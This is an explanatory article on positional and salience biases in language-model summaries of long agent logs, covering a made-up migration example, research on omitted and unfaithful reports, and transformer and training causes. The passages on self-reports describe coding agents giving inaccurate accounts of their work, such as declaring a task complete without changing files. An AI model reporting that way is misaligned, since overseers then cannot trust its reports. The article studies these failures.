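# Positional and salience biases when language models summarize very long logs

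## What an agent log contains and what a summary can lose

Positional bias and salience bias are distortions that appear when a large language model summarizes a long text. Positional bias occurs when a passage's place in the input, regardless of its content, changes how much the passage influences the summary. Extra weight on the start of the input is called primacy (often "lead bias" in work on summaries), and extra weight on the end is called recency. Salience bias is a preference for striking, repeated or lengthy material over less noticeable material that matters more to the outcome.

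Positional and salience biases are a nuisance in a summary of a news article, since a reader can check the article in two minutes. They are more serious in a summary of an AI agent's log, which can run to hundreds of entries, because the person who asked for the work often reads only a short account of it. Most measurements of the two biases come from books, interviews, meeting transcripts and other documents. Studies of agent logs are newer and fewer, and results about novels may not apply to a list of shell commands.

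### Agents, steps and logs

A language model takes in text and continues it, so it cannot open a file or query a database by itself. An agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. The model writes a request (a tool call), and a surrounding program, known as the scaffold, carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. A run is one execution of a task, from the instruction to the agent's final message.

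An agent log is the ordered record of a run. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, sort its contents into the user's query, tool inputs, tool outputs, the model's own reflections, errors and the final response. They separate tool inputs from tool outputs so a reader can tell what the agent wrote from what the environment returned. Raw logs also contain timestamps, call identifiers and other clutter.

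Each recorded entry is a step, but researchers divide logs into steps differently. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026) counts turns, each made up of a model call, its reasoning, its tool calls and their outputs. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of failed runs averaging about 156 steps, a single model output can span five steps. Lengths from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

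Models read text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. An agent that keeps its full history sends all of it back to the model at every turn, so the input grows as file contents, search results and test output accumulate. Eventually it can exceed the window, which was about 262,000 tokens in experiments by Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues. Even when a log fits, models do not treat all parts of it equally.

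Attention is how a model uses the tokens it has already read. At each position, the model scores every token up to that point for relevance and turns the scores into positive weights (a) that add up to one. It then takes the weighted average of the vectors (v), or lists of numbers, that represent those tokens: output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ. It does this many times in parallel in each layer before it predicts the next token. Because the weights add up to one, a larger weight on one token leaves less for the others. In an input of 200,000 tokens, the average weight is 1/200,000, and a few tokens can get far more than that. All information from the log reaches the summary through these weighted averages, but a small weight in one layer doesn't prove that the model ignored a token, since the information can travel by other routes.

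### An invented migration

In a hypothetical example, a company asks an agent to move its orders database to a new server, and the run takes 300 steps.

At step 60 the old server stops responding. Error messages fill the log while the agent waits and retries, then the server comes back, and the outage does no damage. At step 140 the agent runs a command to copy the 9,870 rows of the orders table. The command copies only 9,412 and exits without an error. The only trace of the shortfall is one line of output that gives both numbers. At step 298 the tests pass because they check that the new tables exist and answer queries, but don't count rows. The new database is missing 458 orders, about 4.6 percent of the total.

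A language model then condenses the log:

> The task was to move the orders database to a new server. Early in the run the old server went down and the agent lost its connection. It retried until the server came back, and the outage caused no damage. The agent then created the new tables, ran the copy commands and pointed the application at the new server. All tests passed at the end of the run.

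Every sentence in this summary is true, and a manager who read it would probably retire the old server. Zhang and colleagues would label step 140 the decisive error, the earliest step to introduce a mistake that causes the failure and is never repaired.

### Omission, falsehood and wrong weight

The migration summary fails on coverage, the share of required events that a summary includes. Suppose four events are required: the new tables, the short copy, the switch of the application and the test result. The summary includes three, so its coverage is 75 percent. Its faithfulness, the degree to which the source supports what the summary contains, is 100 percent. Neither figure shows that the missing event should have stopped the migration.

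Omissions are hard to detect because they leave no words in the summary to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) note in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. The researchers built 80 pairs of meeting-transcript summaries in which one summary contained a chosen fact and the other left it out. They scored each checking method by how often it rated a summary that omitted the fact as more suspect than one that included it, where guessing gives 0.5. The best existing method they tried scored 0.640. Their own method replaces the fact in the transcript with a plausible alternative and measures how much less probable the unchanged summary becomes under a language model. It scored between 0.764 and 0.825 across four models, but a simpler version fell to about 0.6 after they subtracted the effect of harmless rewording. It is therefore hard to automate checking whether a summary contains a fact, even when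 the fact is already known.

High faithfulness doesn't guarantee good coverage in practice either. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read recent novels to judge model-written summaries of them. Readers accepted about 91 percent of the individual claims from Claude 3 Opus, the most faithful of the models tested (all now dated), but complained of omissions in 52 percent of its summaries.

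A different version of the migration summary might say "The agent copied all 9,870 rows." This would be unfaithful, and a checker can catch it by comparing the sentence with step 140 of the log. "The agent verified that the data arrived intact" is a subtler case, because it claims more than the passing tests show. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, count both as unfaithful, but they distinguish claims that the record contradicts from claims that go beyond it, since an unsupported claim may still be true.

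One of their real cases resembles the invented one. A user reported missing database tables, and the agent added code to create them and announced that the tables would now exist. This was false, because the code silently discarded every instruction that began with a comment, and all of the instructions it was supposed to run did.

The remaining failure is giving an event the wrong weight. A summary might spend three sentences on the outage and one on the tests, then close with "with a minor difference in row counts on one table". It mentions the difference and contains nothing strictly false, yet most readers would move on without looking into it. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) offer a way to separate the components of this failure. They gave models six true facts about a decision, three favorable and three adverse, and compared a neutral summary with one written under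 an institutional goal such as increasing enrollment. They scored which facts appeared, how much text each side received, which side came first, whether numbers were kept, and how the wording colored the facts ("just $8,900" for a maximum cost of $8,900).

The goal hardly changed which facts appeared. In each of the 12 model configurations, the balance between favorable and adverse facts moved by less than a tenth of one fact on average, but ordering and wording shifted toward the goal. A test that only checked whether each fact was present would have missed most of the distortion. These were short decision summaries written under an explicit incentive, so they show that emphasis can shift without a change in coverage, but not how far it shifts in a neutral summary of a long log. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that emphasis also shifts without an incentive. Their readers of novels objected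 to overemphasis in 21 percent of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and to underemphasis in 12.5 percent.

The line between these failures is unclear when a summary mentions a step but omits an important detail. The migration summary, for example, mentions the copy ("ran the copy commands") but not the row count. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, give good reason not to count such a mention as coverage. They asked a model questions about coding runs, once with only the agent's reports and once with the full record. Two human annotators then examined a sample of the facts that the reports failed to convey. By their estimates, 55 and 59 percent of the lost information concerned matters that the reports mentioned without enough detail to answer the question. Adding another bare mention made no detectable difference, but adding the underlying evidence did. A summary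 should therefore count as covering step 140 only if a reader can learn from it that rows are missing.

### Who writes the summary

In a third-party summary, a separate model condenses the log. This can happen after the run has ended, as in the pipeline of Vineis and colleagues and in the activity summaries that a model wrote to help Zhang and colleagues' annotators navigate the logs. It can also happen during a run. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) describes a "summarizer LLM" that condenses older turns and leaves the most recent ones unchanged.

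A self-report is the final message in which an agent describes its own run. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares it with the plan the agent states in advance and with the log. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the scaffold records the log as the calls happen, so a reader can check the other two against it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against treating an agent's self-report as authoritative, because the agent generates it from whatever its context holds at that moment, which may include checklists and summaries of earlier attempts. In one practitioner's account, a resumed agent inherited a nearly finished task list and an unmodified copy of the code. It ticked off the remaining items and declared the task complete without changing any files.

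The difference affects how to diagnose the migration summary. A separate model with the whole log in its window had the line "9,412 of 9,870" available and left it out. An agent at step 300 may have lost that line much earlier, if its older history was replaced with a summary to save space. The two could write identical paragraphs, but only the first would clearly show what a model selects from a complete record.

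Another problem with self-reports is that the writer has seen material that the reader has not, which may also affect third-party summaries to a lesser degree. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, found replies full of run names and labels that the agent had coined while working. Even if such a reply is faithful and complete, the person who asked for it may learn very little from it.

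### What has to go, and what decides it

If each sentence of a ten-sentence summary described one step of a 300-step run, the summary would cover about 3 percent of the run. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. They call some shortfall inevitable, since a report that referred to every action would be as long as the log. Book summaries are even more compressed. The novels in *FABLES* averaged about 121,000 tokens and their summaries about 594, a ratio of roughly 200 to one.

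A summary can group many steps into one sentence, so "ran the copy commands" might stand for forty steps. Grouping saves words, but it omits whatever made one step different from the rest, which in this case was the row count.

Omission is not a fault in itself, so criticizing a summary requires a standard for what it should include. Researchers often take that standard as given. Karkehabadi and colleagues state that choosing which facts to test is outside their method. Xu and colleagues had two language models judge whether particular facts about a run would matter to a supervisor. The models agreed on 87 percent of the facts, which is decent but leaves some real disagreement. The standard is clearer for failed runs, because a summary of a failure should include the decisive error.

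Ideally, a summary would select steps by how much they affected the outcome. Primacy bias would instead favor the instruction and the opening steps of the migration, recency bias would favor the passing tests at step 298, and salience bias would favor the outage, with its screens of repeated errors. *BooookScore* (2023) reports a milder, related problem in book summaries, where annotators marked details that add nothing to the main plot as "salience" errors. None of the three biases would favor step 140, a single line 47 percent of the way through the run. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) reports that models handle this middle region less faithfully when they summarize sets of documents, too. Step 140 also looks like what anyone would expect of a migration, a copy command that ran and exited cleanly.

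The short copy's position in the log, its lack of warnings and its fit with the expected story all make the summary more likely to omit the missing rows. This combination is realistic, but the summary alone can't show which factor caused the omission. Separating them would require altered versions of the log, one with the short copy moved to step 5 and another with it left at step 140 but followed by a page of warnings, with everything else the same.

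## How transformer architecture favors the start and end of the input

Moving the short copy from step 140 to step 5 might change the summary even if every other line of the log stayed the same. This is partly because of how the model is built. Almost all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each combine an attention step with further processing of each token on its own. Even before training, a token's position in the input can affect its influence on the output. The causal mask and the residual connections are enough to produce this effect, and the positional encoding can change it once training begins.

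The evidence comes from mathematics, small artificial tasks and short stretches of ordinary text, none longer than 2,048 tokens. It includes no agent logs or summaries.

### The causal mask and the residual path

A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so a causal mask sets the attention weight on every later position to zero. In a 200,000-token input, the first position can draw only on itself, the second on two tokens and the last on all 200,000. The first token therefore feeds into every position, and each later token feeds into one fewer, until the last feeds only into its own.

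The model predicts the next token at the last position. In a single layer, the mask doesn't make this position favor early tokens, because it can weigh all the tokens equally. The bias starts in the second layer, where each position already holds a blend of the tokens up to that point, and every blend contains some of the first token. The last position therefore receives information from the first token both directly and through all the positions in between, and each further layer repeats the process.

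Residual connections counteract this. Each layer adds the attention output to a position's existing representation instead of replacing that representation. Each token's own content can therefore pass through the layers unmixed, and the last position keeps some information about the last token even as attention adds information from earlier ones.

Four tokens are enough to show both effects. Suppose attention is uniform, so position i gives weight 1/i to each token up to i. The matrix C holds these weights, with one row for each position:

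| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Position 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The entries in the last row are equal, so one layer gives no positional bias at the final position. Multiplying C by itself gives the shares after two layers. Token 1's share of the final position is then 1/4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or about 0.52, because all four positions contain some of it after the first layer. Token 4's share is 1/4 × 1/4, or about 0.06, because only the last position contains it.

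Now let half of each layer's output come from the residual path. The matrix for one layer becomes (I + C)/2, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every token where it is. The final position then holds these shares:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, 2 layers | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Half residual, 2 layers | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
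| Half residual, 10 layers | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With attention alone, the shares fall steadily from the first token to the last, which is pure primacy. Adding the residual path raises the last token's share and leaves a dip in the middle. Researchers associate this U-shape with the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models make poorer use of information from the middle of a long input. But after ten layers the first token dominates, because token 4 keeps only 62.5 percent of its share at each layer and so has less than 1 percent of it left. Real models have dozens of layers, so a residual path with a fixed share of one half can't explain why they still respond to recent tokens.

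### Collapse onto the first token

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved the general version of the result in the attention-only row. They treat the mask as a directed graph with an arrow from token j to position i whenever i can attend to j. A token's content can reach later positions along paths through this graph, and each layer adds one arrow to a path. They call the first token a center node because paths lead from it to every position.

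Their theorem assumes that the model's weight matrices stay bounded. Softmax, the function that turns relevance scores into attention weights, gives every allowed connection a weight above zero, and bounded matrices keep that weight at or above some minimum, ε. Each layer therefore moves at least a little more of the total onto the first token. After t layers, token j's share is at most a constant times (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t, which shrinks to zero as t grows for every token except the first, whatever the tokens contain.

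The theorem leaves out residual connections, and deep trained models don't collapse in this way. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) try to explain this gap in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. They describe each layer by the matrix (1 − λ)I + λA, where A holds the attention weights and λ is the share of the layer's output that comes from attention. Multiplying these matrices across all the layers, a technique called attention rollout, gives each input token's contribution to the final position. Earlier versions of rollout ignored the residual path or fixed λ at one half. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimate λ separately for each layer from the relative sizes of the attention output and the residual stream.

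The rollout collapses onto the first token if the sum of λ across layers grows without limit, as it does for any fixed positive λ. If the sum stays finite, later tokens keep a share however many layers are added. In the four-token example, if λ starts at 1/2 and halves at every layer, the sum never exceeds 1, and token 4 keeps about 42 percent of the final position at any depth.

Herasimchyk and colleagues' result implies that the total amount of mixing matters more than the number of layers, so a deep model that mixes only a little at each layer can still give recent tokens plenty of weight. No real model has infinitely many layers, and they don't claim that the λ values they measured would add up to a finite sum if the stack continued.

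They also analyze finite depth, assuming that attention shifts toward later tokens as the attending position moves later. Under that assumption, causal masking shifts influence toward the start of the input, while a stronger residual path or a positional encoding that favors recent tokens shifts it toward the end. These opposing effects often produce a U-shape, but not always. In their three-token counterexample, token 3 places 98 percent of its attention on token 2, which ends up with about 84 percent of the influence.

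To test the theory, they measured how strongly ten trained models' next-token predictions responded to small changes in each input token. They compared the resulting profiles with the rollouts on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means that all the influence is at opposite ends. Across three collections of text, with inputs of 256 tokens, the average distance was 0.62 for attention-only rollout, 0.60 with λ fixed at one half and 0.09 with the measured values of λ. The measured values also gave the closest match at 2,048 tokens.

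A further experiment is more persuasive than the close fit because the researchers made their predictions before seeing the results. In six of the models, they multiplied the output of every attention step by 0.8 or 1.2 and measured how the influence of the start and end of the input changed. The changes were in the direction the theory predicted in all 24 comparisons, but most were smaller than predicted and four were too small to distinguish from zero.

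### The U-shape in untrained models

All ten models were already trained, and the measured values of λ reflect that training. Chowdhury (2026) argues in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that attributing the bias to architecture is therefore partly circular, and starts from random weights instead. When queries and keys (the vectors whose match determines the attention scores) are random, no token systematically scores higher than another, so the average attention pattern is uniform, as in matrix C.

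For very long inputs he derives an exact formula for influence at each position. Let x run from 0 at the start of the input to 1 at the end, and let H be the number of layers. With attention alone, the influence density is:

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With attention alone, one layer gives a density of 1, the average, everywhere, and two layers give ln(1/x), which climbs steeply toward the start. With residual connections and a fixed attention share α, there is a separate spike of size (1 − α)^H at the last token after H layers. The rest of the profile is a weighted sum of the attention-only densities for r = 1 to H layers. Each weight is the binomial probability that influence passes through attention in r of the H layers and along the residual path in the others.

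Chowdhury compared this formula's predictions with measurements from an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, a small 24-layer model, on inputs of 2,048 tokens. The predicted and measured profiles ranked positions almost identically (rank correlation 0.99). Untrained GPT-2 models with 12 and 24 layers also showed a U-shape. This is good evidence that the bias can appear without training, at least in the standard design.

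The size of the bias is less settled. Chowdhury describes the middle as a "dead zone" whose influence shrinks factorially with depth, and the spike at the end as constant in size. Neither holds for every α in his formula. With 24 layers, 2,048 tokens and an attention share of 0.5, the token halfway through the input and the last token each get roughly 0.01 percent of the average token's share of influence, so the rise at the end almost disappears. With an attention share of 0.2, the halfway token gets about 13 percent of the average and the last token nearly ten times the average. The U-shape in a deep untrained network therefore depends on the residual path carrying most of each layer's output.

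Chowdhury's model also gives a curve that falls throughout the input except for one raised token at the end. Herasimchyk and colleagues point this out, and the trained models they measured have broader profiles. In a summarization prompt, the last token usually belongs to the request to summarize the log or to a formatting marker after it. The tests that passed at step 298 come earlier, so a one-token spike would not favor them. As the model writes the summary, its own words become the most recent tokens, and the end of the log moves further back.

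### Rotary encoding and distance

Attention scores by themselves contain no information about token order, so most models add a positional encoding. A popular one, rotary positional encoding (RoPE), splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a plane. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) explains that RoPE rotates each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, and after the rotation it depends on the tokens' positions only through the distance between them.

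If a query arrow and a key arrow point the same way before the rotation and both turn by 1/10,000 of a radian per token, their contribution to the score is proportional to cos(distance/10,000). The cosine is 0.995 at a distance of 1,000 tokens and 0.54 at 10,000 tokens. So RoPE can favor recent tokens, but this contribution falls only gradually with distance.

Wu and colleagues proved that this decay occurs if the arrows start out nearly aligned and the rotation across the whole input stays within half a turn. At 1/10,000 of a radian per token, half a turn takes about 31,400 tokens. Beyond that the cosine rises again, and at about 62,800 tokens it returns to its starting value. The proof therefore doesn't cover a log of 200,000 tokens at that speed. Models can use slower rotations, and the Qwen2 model that Chowdhury tested has a setting that slows the slowest pair roughly a hundredfold.

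The direction of RoPE's positional bias depends on content. *LLM Biases* (2026) gives the general formula, in which each pair of numbers has its own strength and starting angle, both set by the content. RoPE can therefore produce a positional bias that doesn't particularly favor early or recent tokens. The common claim that RoPE causes recency bias is true for some queries and keys, but it doesn't follow from the encoding itself.

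The effect of distance is easier to follow in ALiBi, an encoding that subtracts a fixed penalty m from the attention score for each token of distance. Within a single layer, attention falls exponentially with distance. Over many layers, the mask's bias toward the start partly cancels this. Wu and colleagues calculate that after t layers, cumulative attention peaks about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back, so the peak moves further back with more layers and closer with a stronger penalty. With the penalty of 0.8 from their experiments, the peak in a 24-layer network would be about 20 tokens back.

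Depth and positional encoding also had opposing effects in small attention-only networks trained to find a matching item in a list of eight. The training data had no positional bias. Deeper networks favored early items more, while ALiBi and RoPE both reduced that preference, with ALiBi reducing it more.

Chowdhury argues that RoPE plays no role in the original U-shape. Rotating random query and key vectors makes no difference on average because they have no preferred direction, and his untrained Qwen2 had nearly the same profile with RoPE switched off. This is convincing for an untrained model. His suggestion that changes to RoPE merely treat a symptom is much less convincing, because training gives queries and keys preferred directions, and rotation then matters. Herasimchyk and colleagues count a recency-favoring encoding as a separate cause of bias, but their formal result covers encodings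 like ALiBi that add a term to the attention score. For RoPE, they had to use attention patterns from trained models on real text, because removing the content would also have removed the rotary signal, so their close fit for those models doesn't isolate RoPE's contribution.

The causal mask also provides positional information that RoPE lacks. RoPE represents only relative distance, yet *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) finds information about absolute position in the attention scores of models that use RoPE. The paper attributes this partly to the mask, because later tokens divide their attention among more tokens. It attributes the rest to the residual stream, where the first position differs from all the others because it can attend only to itself.

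### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a position, usually the first token, that receives far more attention than its content seems to justify. One explanation is that models learn to put surplus attention there, since attention weights have to add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant.

Wu and colleagues connect sinks to the center nodes in their graphs. If each position can attend to only a fixed number of preceding tokens, the first token of the whole input is still the only center node. If every position can attend to an opening block of tokens, every token in that block is a center node. They cite earlier experiments that found sinks in exactly those places. They also cite work that weakened the sinks by replacing softmax with a function that can set a weight to zero, which also fits their account.

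Chowdhury makes the stronger claim that the geometry of the network forces sinks to exist and that training only makes use of them later. But no layer of his idealized untrained network contains a sink. Position 2,048 gives the first token a weight of 1/2,048, the same as every other token. The first token gains influence only when its small shares add up across layers, whereas researchers usually identify a sink by its high weight within a layer. Geometry may explain why the first token is a convenient place for surplus attention, but the high weights must have another cause. Wu and colleagues found sinks within layers even when the data had no positional bias, but they had trained those networks.

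Sinks are also weak evidence about what a summary will contain. A strong sink on the first token of a migration log, for example, doesn't mean that the summary will emphasize the opening steps, because a large weight adds almost nothing to the attention output if that token's vector is close to zero. Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore included the vectors as well as the weights when they analyzed RoPE models.

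### Sliding windows, sparse attention and hybrids

Everything so far assumes that each position can attend to all earlier ones. Full attention requires a lot of computation for long inputs, so some models restrict it. In sliding-window attention, each position can draw on only a fixed number of recent tokens, so older information can reach the end only by moving forward through successive layers, at most one window per layer. Wu and colleagues show that in an attention-only network of this kind, the first token's influence still comes to dominate as layers are added, though more slowly when the window is small.

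In a network of ordinary depth, distance may be the bigger problem. With a sliding window of 4,096 tokens, each layer can carry information forward by at most 4,095 positions. Information from the first token of a 200,000-token log would need 49 layers to reach the end, and the row count at step 140, if it sits 47 percent of the way through, would need 26. In a 36-layer model with only sliding windows, the row count could reach the end but the opening instruction could not. A hybrid model avoids this limit by including some layers with full attention, each of which can carry information the whole distance. Sparse attention restricts each position to a selection of earlier tokens, so its positional bias depends on how the model selects them.

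Measurements of models with sliding-window or sparse attention are scarce in this line of work. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, note that their method would need changes before it could handle such layers. In GPT-Neo, an older model, they found that the preference for early words rose and fell between layers, and they suspect its alternating local and global attention is the cause. Herasimchyk and colleagues tested ten models, including SmolLM3, a 2025 model that uses RoPE in some layers and no positional encoding in others. Their theory fitted SmolLM3 about as well as the rest, but this result is no guide to sliding windows because SmolLM3 is a hybrid of positional encodings. Neither these two groups nor Chowdhury tested a 2025 or 2026 model with sliding-window or sparse attention, so the U-shaped profile is still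 an extrapolation for those designs.

### From influence to an omitted event

Even if the model that summarizes the migration log has a clear U-shaped profile, the measurements don't show that this profile is why the summary leaves out the missing rows.

The profiles are averages over many texts, so they show how much a typical token in the middle affects the output, and the line "9,412 of 9,870" isn't typical. Attention in a trained model depends on content, and a mismatch between two numbers could attract a lot of it from any position. Chowdhury found a related effect when he joined unrelated 300-token excerpts into one input. The pretrained Qwen2, unlike the untrained model, responded strongly to the joins, including those in the middle, but the broad valley remained. The ratio between the highest and lowest influence was about 100 before training and about 1,000 after, so training seems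 to have added local exceptions without removing the general pattern.

These measurements record how much a prediction shifts when a token's vector changes slightly. A model might respond weakly to such a change and still be able to use the token, for example to report the row count when the context calls for it. Chowdhury says that his measure doesn't capture retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to task performance for future work.

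Rahimi and colleagues get somewhat closer to what trained models do, because they estimate how much each input word contributes to a prediction at every layer. They slid a ten-word window along eight texts so that the same words appeared at every position. In all four models, the contribution from each position stayed nearly the same across the texts, and even when the words were in random order. This is strong evidence for a bias that doesn't depend on content. The weight on recent words grew with depth until the final layer relied almost entirely on the word just before the prediction, while the weaker preference for early words peaked in the early layers. But predicting the next word naturally depends on the word before it. A summary requires hundreds of such predictions, and after writing "the agent copied the orders table", the model can still use step 140 of the log for the result.

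The small networks that Wu and colleagues trained give the clearest reason not to attribute position bias to architecture alone. When the training data always put the answer at the end of the list, networks with RoPE learned to favor the end, even though the causal mask favors the start. Accuracy dipped in the middle only when the training data favored both ends. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) concludes from mathematical analysis that the residual path can preserve a preference for recent tokens, but that training determines which positions gain or lose influence.

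## How training data and fine-tuning shape positional bias

An untrained model is already biased toward the start and end of its input because of the causal mask and the residual path. Training can strengthen, weaken or redirect this bias. Researchers have shown this by training small models on artificial tasks and by fine-tuning larger ones on text in which the important passages appear in different positions. They know much less about which features of ordinary training data produce the bias in full-size models. The experiments use word lists, question answering and document summaries, so the results may not carry over to agent logs.

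### Recall tasks that produce a U-shape

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, propose that the U-shape is an adaptation to what a model must retrieve during training. Some predictions depend on information from anywhere in the input, while others depend mostly on what came just before. To separate these demands, the researchers trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from scratch on lists of 64 nouns, using two tasks from research on human memory.

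In free recall, the model had to output every word on the list in any order, so all positions mattered equally. In running span, it had to output only the last one to seven words, so the final word was part of every answer and words further from the end were needed less often. Other copies of the models learned to do both tasks on each list.

Training on the running span task produced a recency bias, as expected from a task that rewards it. After training on free recall, the models recalled nearly every word but usually started from the beginning of the list, so primacy appeared in the order of their output but hardly at all in its accuracy. Training on both tasks gave the GPT-2 models a U-shaped accuracy curve. Llama 3.2 1B still recalled almost everything, but now started from either end of the list.

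Free recall doesn't reward the start of the list, so the primacy must have another cause. Salvatore and colleagues gave the same task to a recurrent network, which reads a list in order, and to T5, whose encoder lets each position attend to later words as well as earlier ones. Only the recurrent network favored the start. This suggests that primacy arises when a model that reads in one direction has to remember every item equally well, although T5 differs from GPT-2 in other ways too.

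They also disrupted the attention layers with strong attention sinks. Free recall got worse, especially for the first word, while running span did not change significantly. In the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, the U-shape disappeared, but accuracy fell across the whole list. The sinks therefore seem to support retrieval from the entire input, not just its beginning.

These experiments show that a mixture of retrieval demands is enough to create a U-shape. A fill-in-the-blank task with the same mixture, which is closer to ordinary language modeling, gave similar results. But Salvatore and colleagues didn't measure how often each demand occurs in real training text, and they acknowledge that other mixtures might have the same effect.

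### Leads, abstracts and conclusions

Real text could plausibly create such a mixture. News reporters put the main facts in the opening paragraph, and scientists state their findings in the abstract and again in the conclusion. A model that learns from many articles and their summaries could do well by relying on the start and end. Wu and colleagues changed the training data of small networks and produced the dip in the middle, which supports part of this explanation.

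For full-size models, the explanation is still a conjecture. *Found in the Middle* (Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) lists pretraining text, architecture and optimization as possible causes of the bias, without choosing among them. A direct test would be to pretrain two models on the same articles, with the paragraphs shuffled for one, but this would be expensive at full scale.

Training on ordinary text can also reduce the bias if the documents are long enough. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Hunyuan-A13B, a Tencent model with 80 billion parameters, on another 200 billion tokens. Three quarters of the data came from documents longer than 32,000 tokens, including web pages, books, papers and code. At intervals during training, the researchers hid a sentence about San Francisco at different depths in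 a long text and measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer. In texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model did worst when the sentence was 30 to 80 percent of the way through. Further training reduced this weakness, even though nobody had arranged the training documents to put key facts in the middle.

The same experiment gives a reason to distrust perfect scores on this kind of test. The model found the sentence every time after about 50 billion tokens of training, but the probability it assigned to the answer kept rising until about 150 billion.

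Chowdhury's results seem to conflict with this, but he measured sensitivity rather than retrieval, and only at the very beginning of training. He trained a small Qwen2 model from random weights for 100 steps and found that the middle lost influence relative to the end. He argues that the middle's weak influence on the output also weakens the training signal for those positions, so the model learns more slowly to use them. Liang and colleagues measured whether a mature model could find a sentence when asked. That task differs from summarization, because a request for a summary doesn't specify which fact to look for.

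### Instructions first, requests last

Conversational fine-tuning, which trains a model on example dialogues with users, might add to the bias. These dialogues often open with a system message, whose instructions apply to every reply, and end with the user's latest request. In *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*, An, Ma and colleagues (2024) suggest that training with system messages teaches models to treat the start as important, and that pretraining adds a preference for the end because nearby words usually help most in predicting the next one. Agent logs have a similar layout, with the task at the start and the outcome at the end, so a bias learned from dialogues could carry over to them.

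An and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and don't test it. Hsieh and colleagues found that Vicuna, a chat model, paid more attention to documents at both ends of the input, even after they shuffled the documents. This doesn't show that dialogue training was responsible. Measuring the same model before and after that training would be much more informative. In the pretrained Qwen2 model that Chowdhury studied, the spike at the last token had spread over the final 10 to 15 percent of the input. He attributes this to the model learning to use a question at the end, but he didn't compare inputs with and without one.

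### Key facts at random positions

An and colleagues tested whether different training data could reduce the bias. They took segments of about 128 tokens from news-like web text and had GPT-4 Turbo write questions about them. They then mixed the relevant segments with unrelated ones to make inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the answer could appear anywhere in them. About 1.1 million examples required information from one segment, and another 300,000 required combining information from two or more. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on these examples and some shorter ones to create FILM-7B.

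The researchers tested it on retrieving sentences from documents, function names from code and entries from lists of database records. Each input had about 32,000 tokens.

| Test | Mistral-7B | FILM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average retrieval score | 47.3 | 85.9 |
| Gap between best and worst positions | 56.2 | 13.9 |
| MuSiQue, multi-step questions (F1) | 20.8 | 39.0 |
| GovReport, report summaries (ROUGE-L) | 33.3 | 33.8 |
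| QMSum, meeting summaries (ROUGE-L) | 24.8 | 25.1 |
| MultiNews, news summaries (ROUGE-L) | 26.8 | 26.9 |

Retrieval became far more even, and some question answering improved greatly, but the summary scores barely moved. ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the model's summary. Adding one crucial fact, such as the row count in the migration log, could easily leave the score almost unchanged. The test procedure also cut the middle out of inputs over 32,000 tokens, so the model never received any events there. These scores therefore can't show whether the training made summaries more even.

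The success of this training doesn't prove that uneven data caused the original bias. FILM-7B's training both added long-context questions and placed their answers at random, and the main comparison with Mistral-7B doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. The training also didn't overcome an architectural limit. When An and colleagues used a sliding attention window of 4,096 tokens, performance dropped sharply once the answer was further back than that.

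This research often focuses on question answering. *Never Lost in the Middle* (2023), for instance, describes position-agnostic training in which a model gathers relevant information in several steps and then answers a question. Zhang et al. (2025) note in *Lost-in-the-Middle in Long-Text Generation* that earlier remedies focused mainly on comprehension and question answering, and less on long-form writing.

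### Training on shuffled documents

Wright, Mujahid and colleagues (2025) study a task closer to log summarization in *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization*. Their models had to copy relevant passages from a long text, then write a summary that answered a question and cited those passages. The positions of the copied passages show which parts of the source a model selected.

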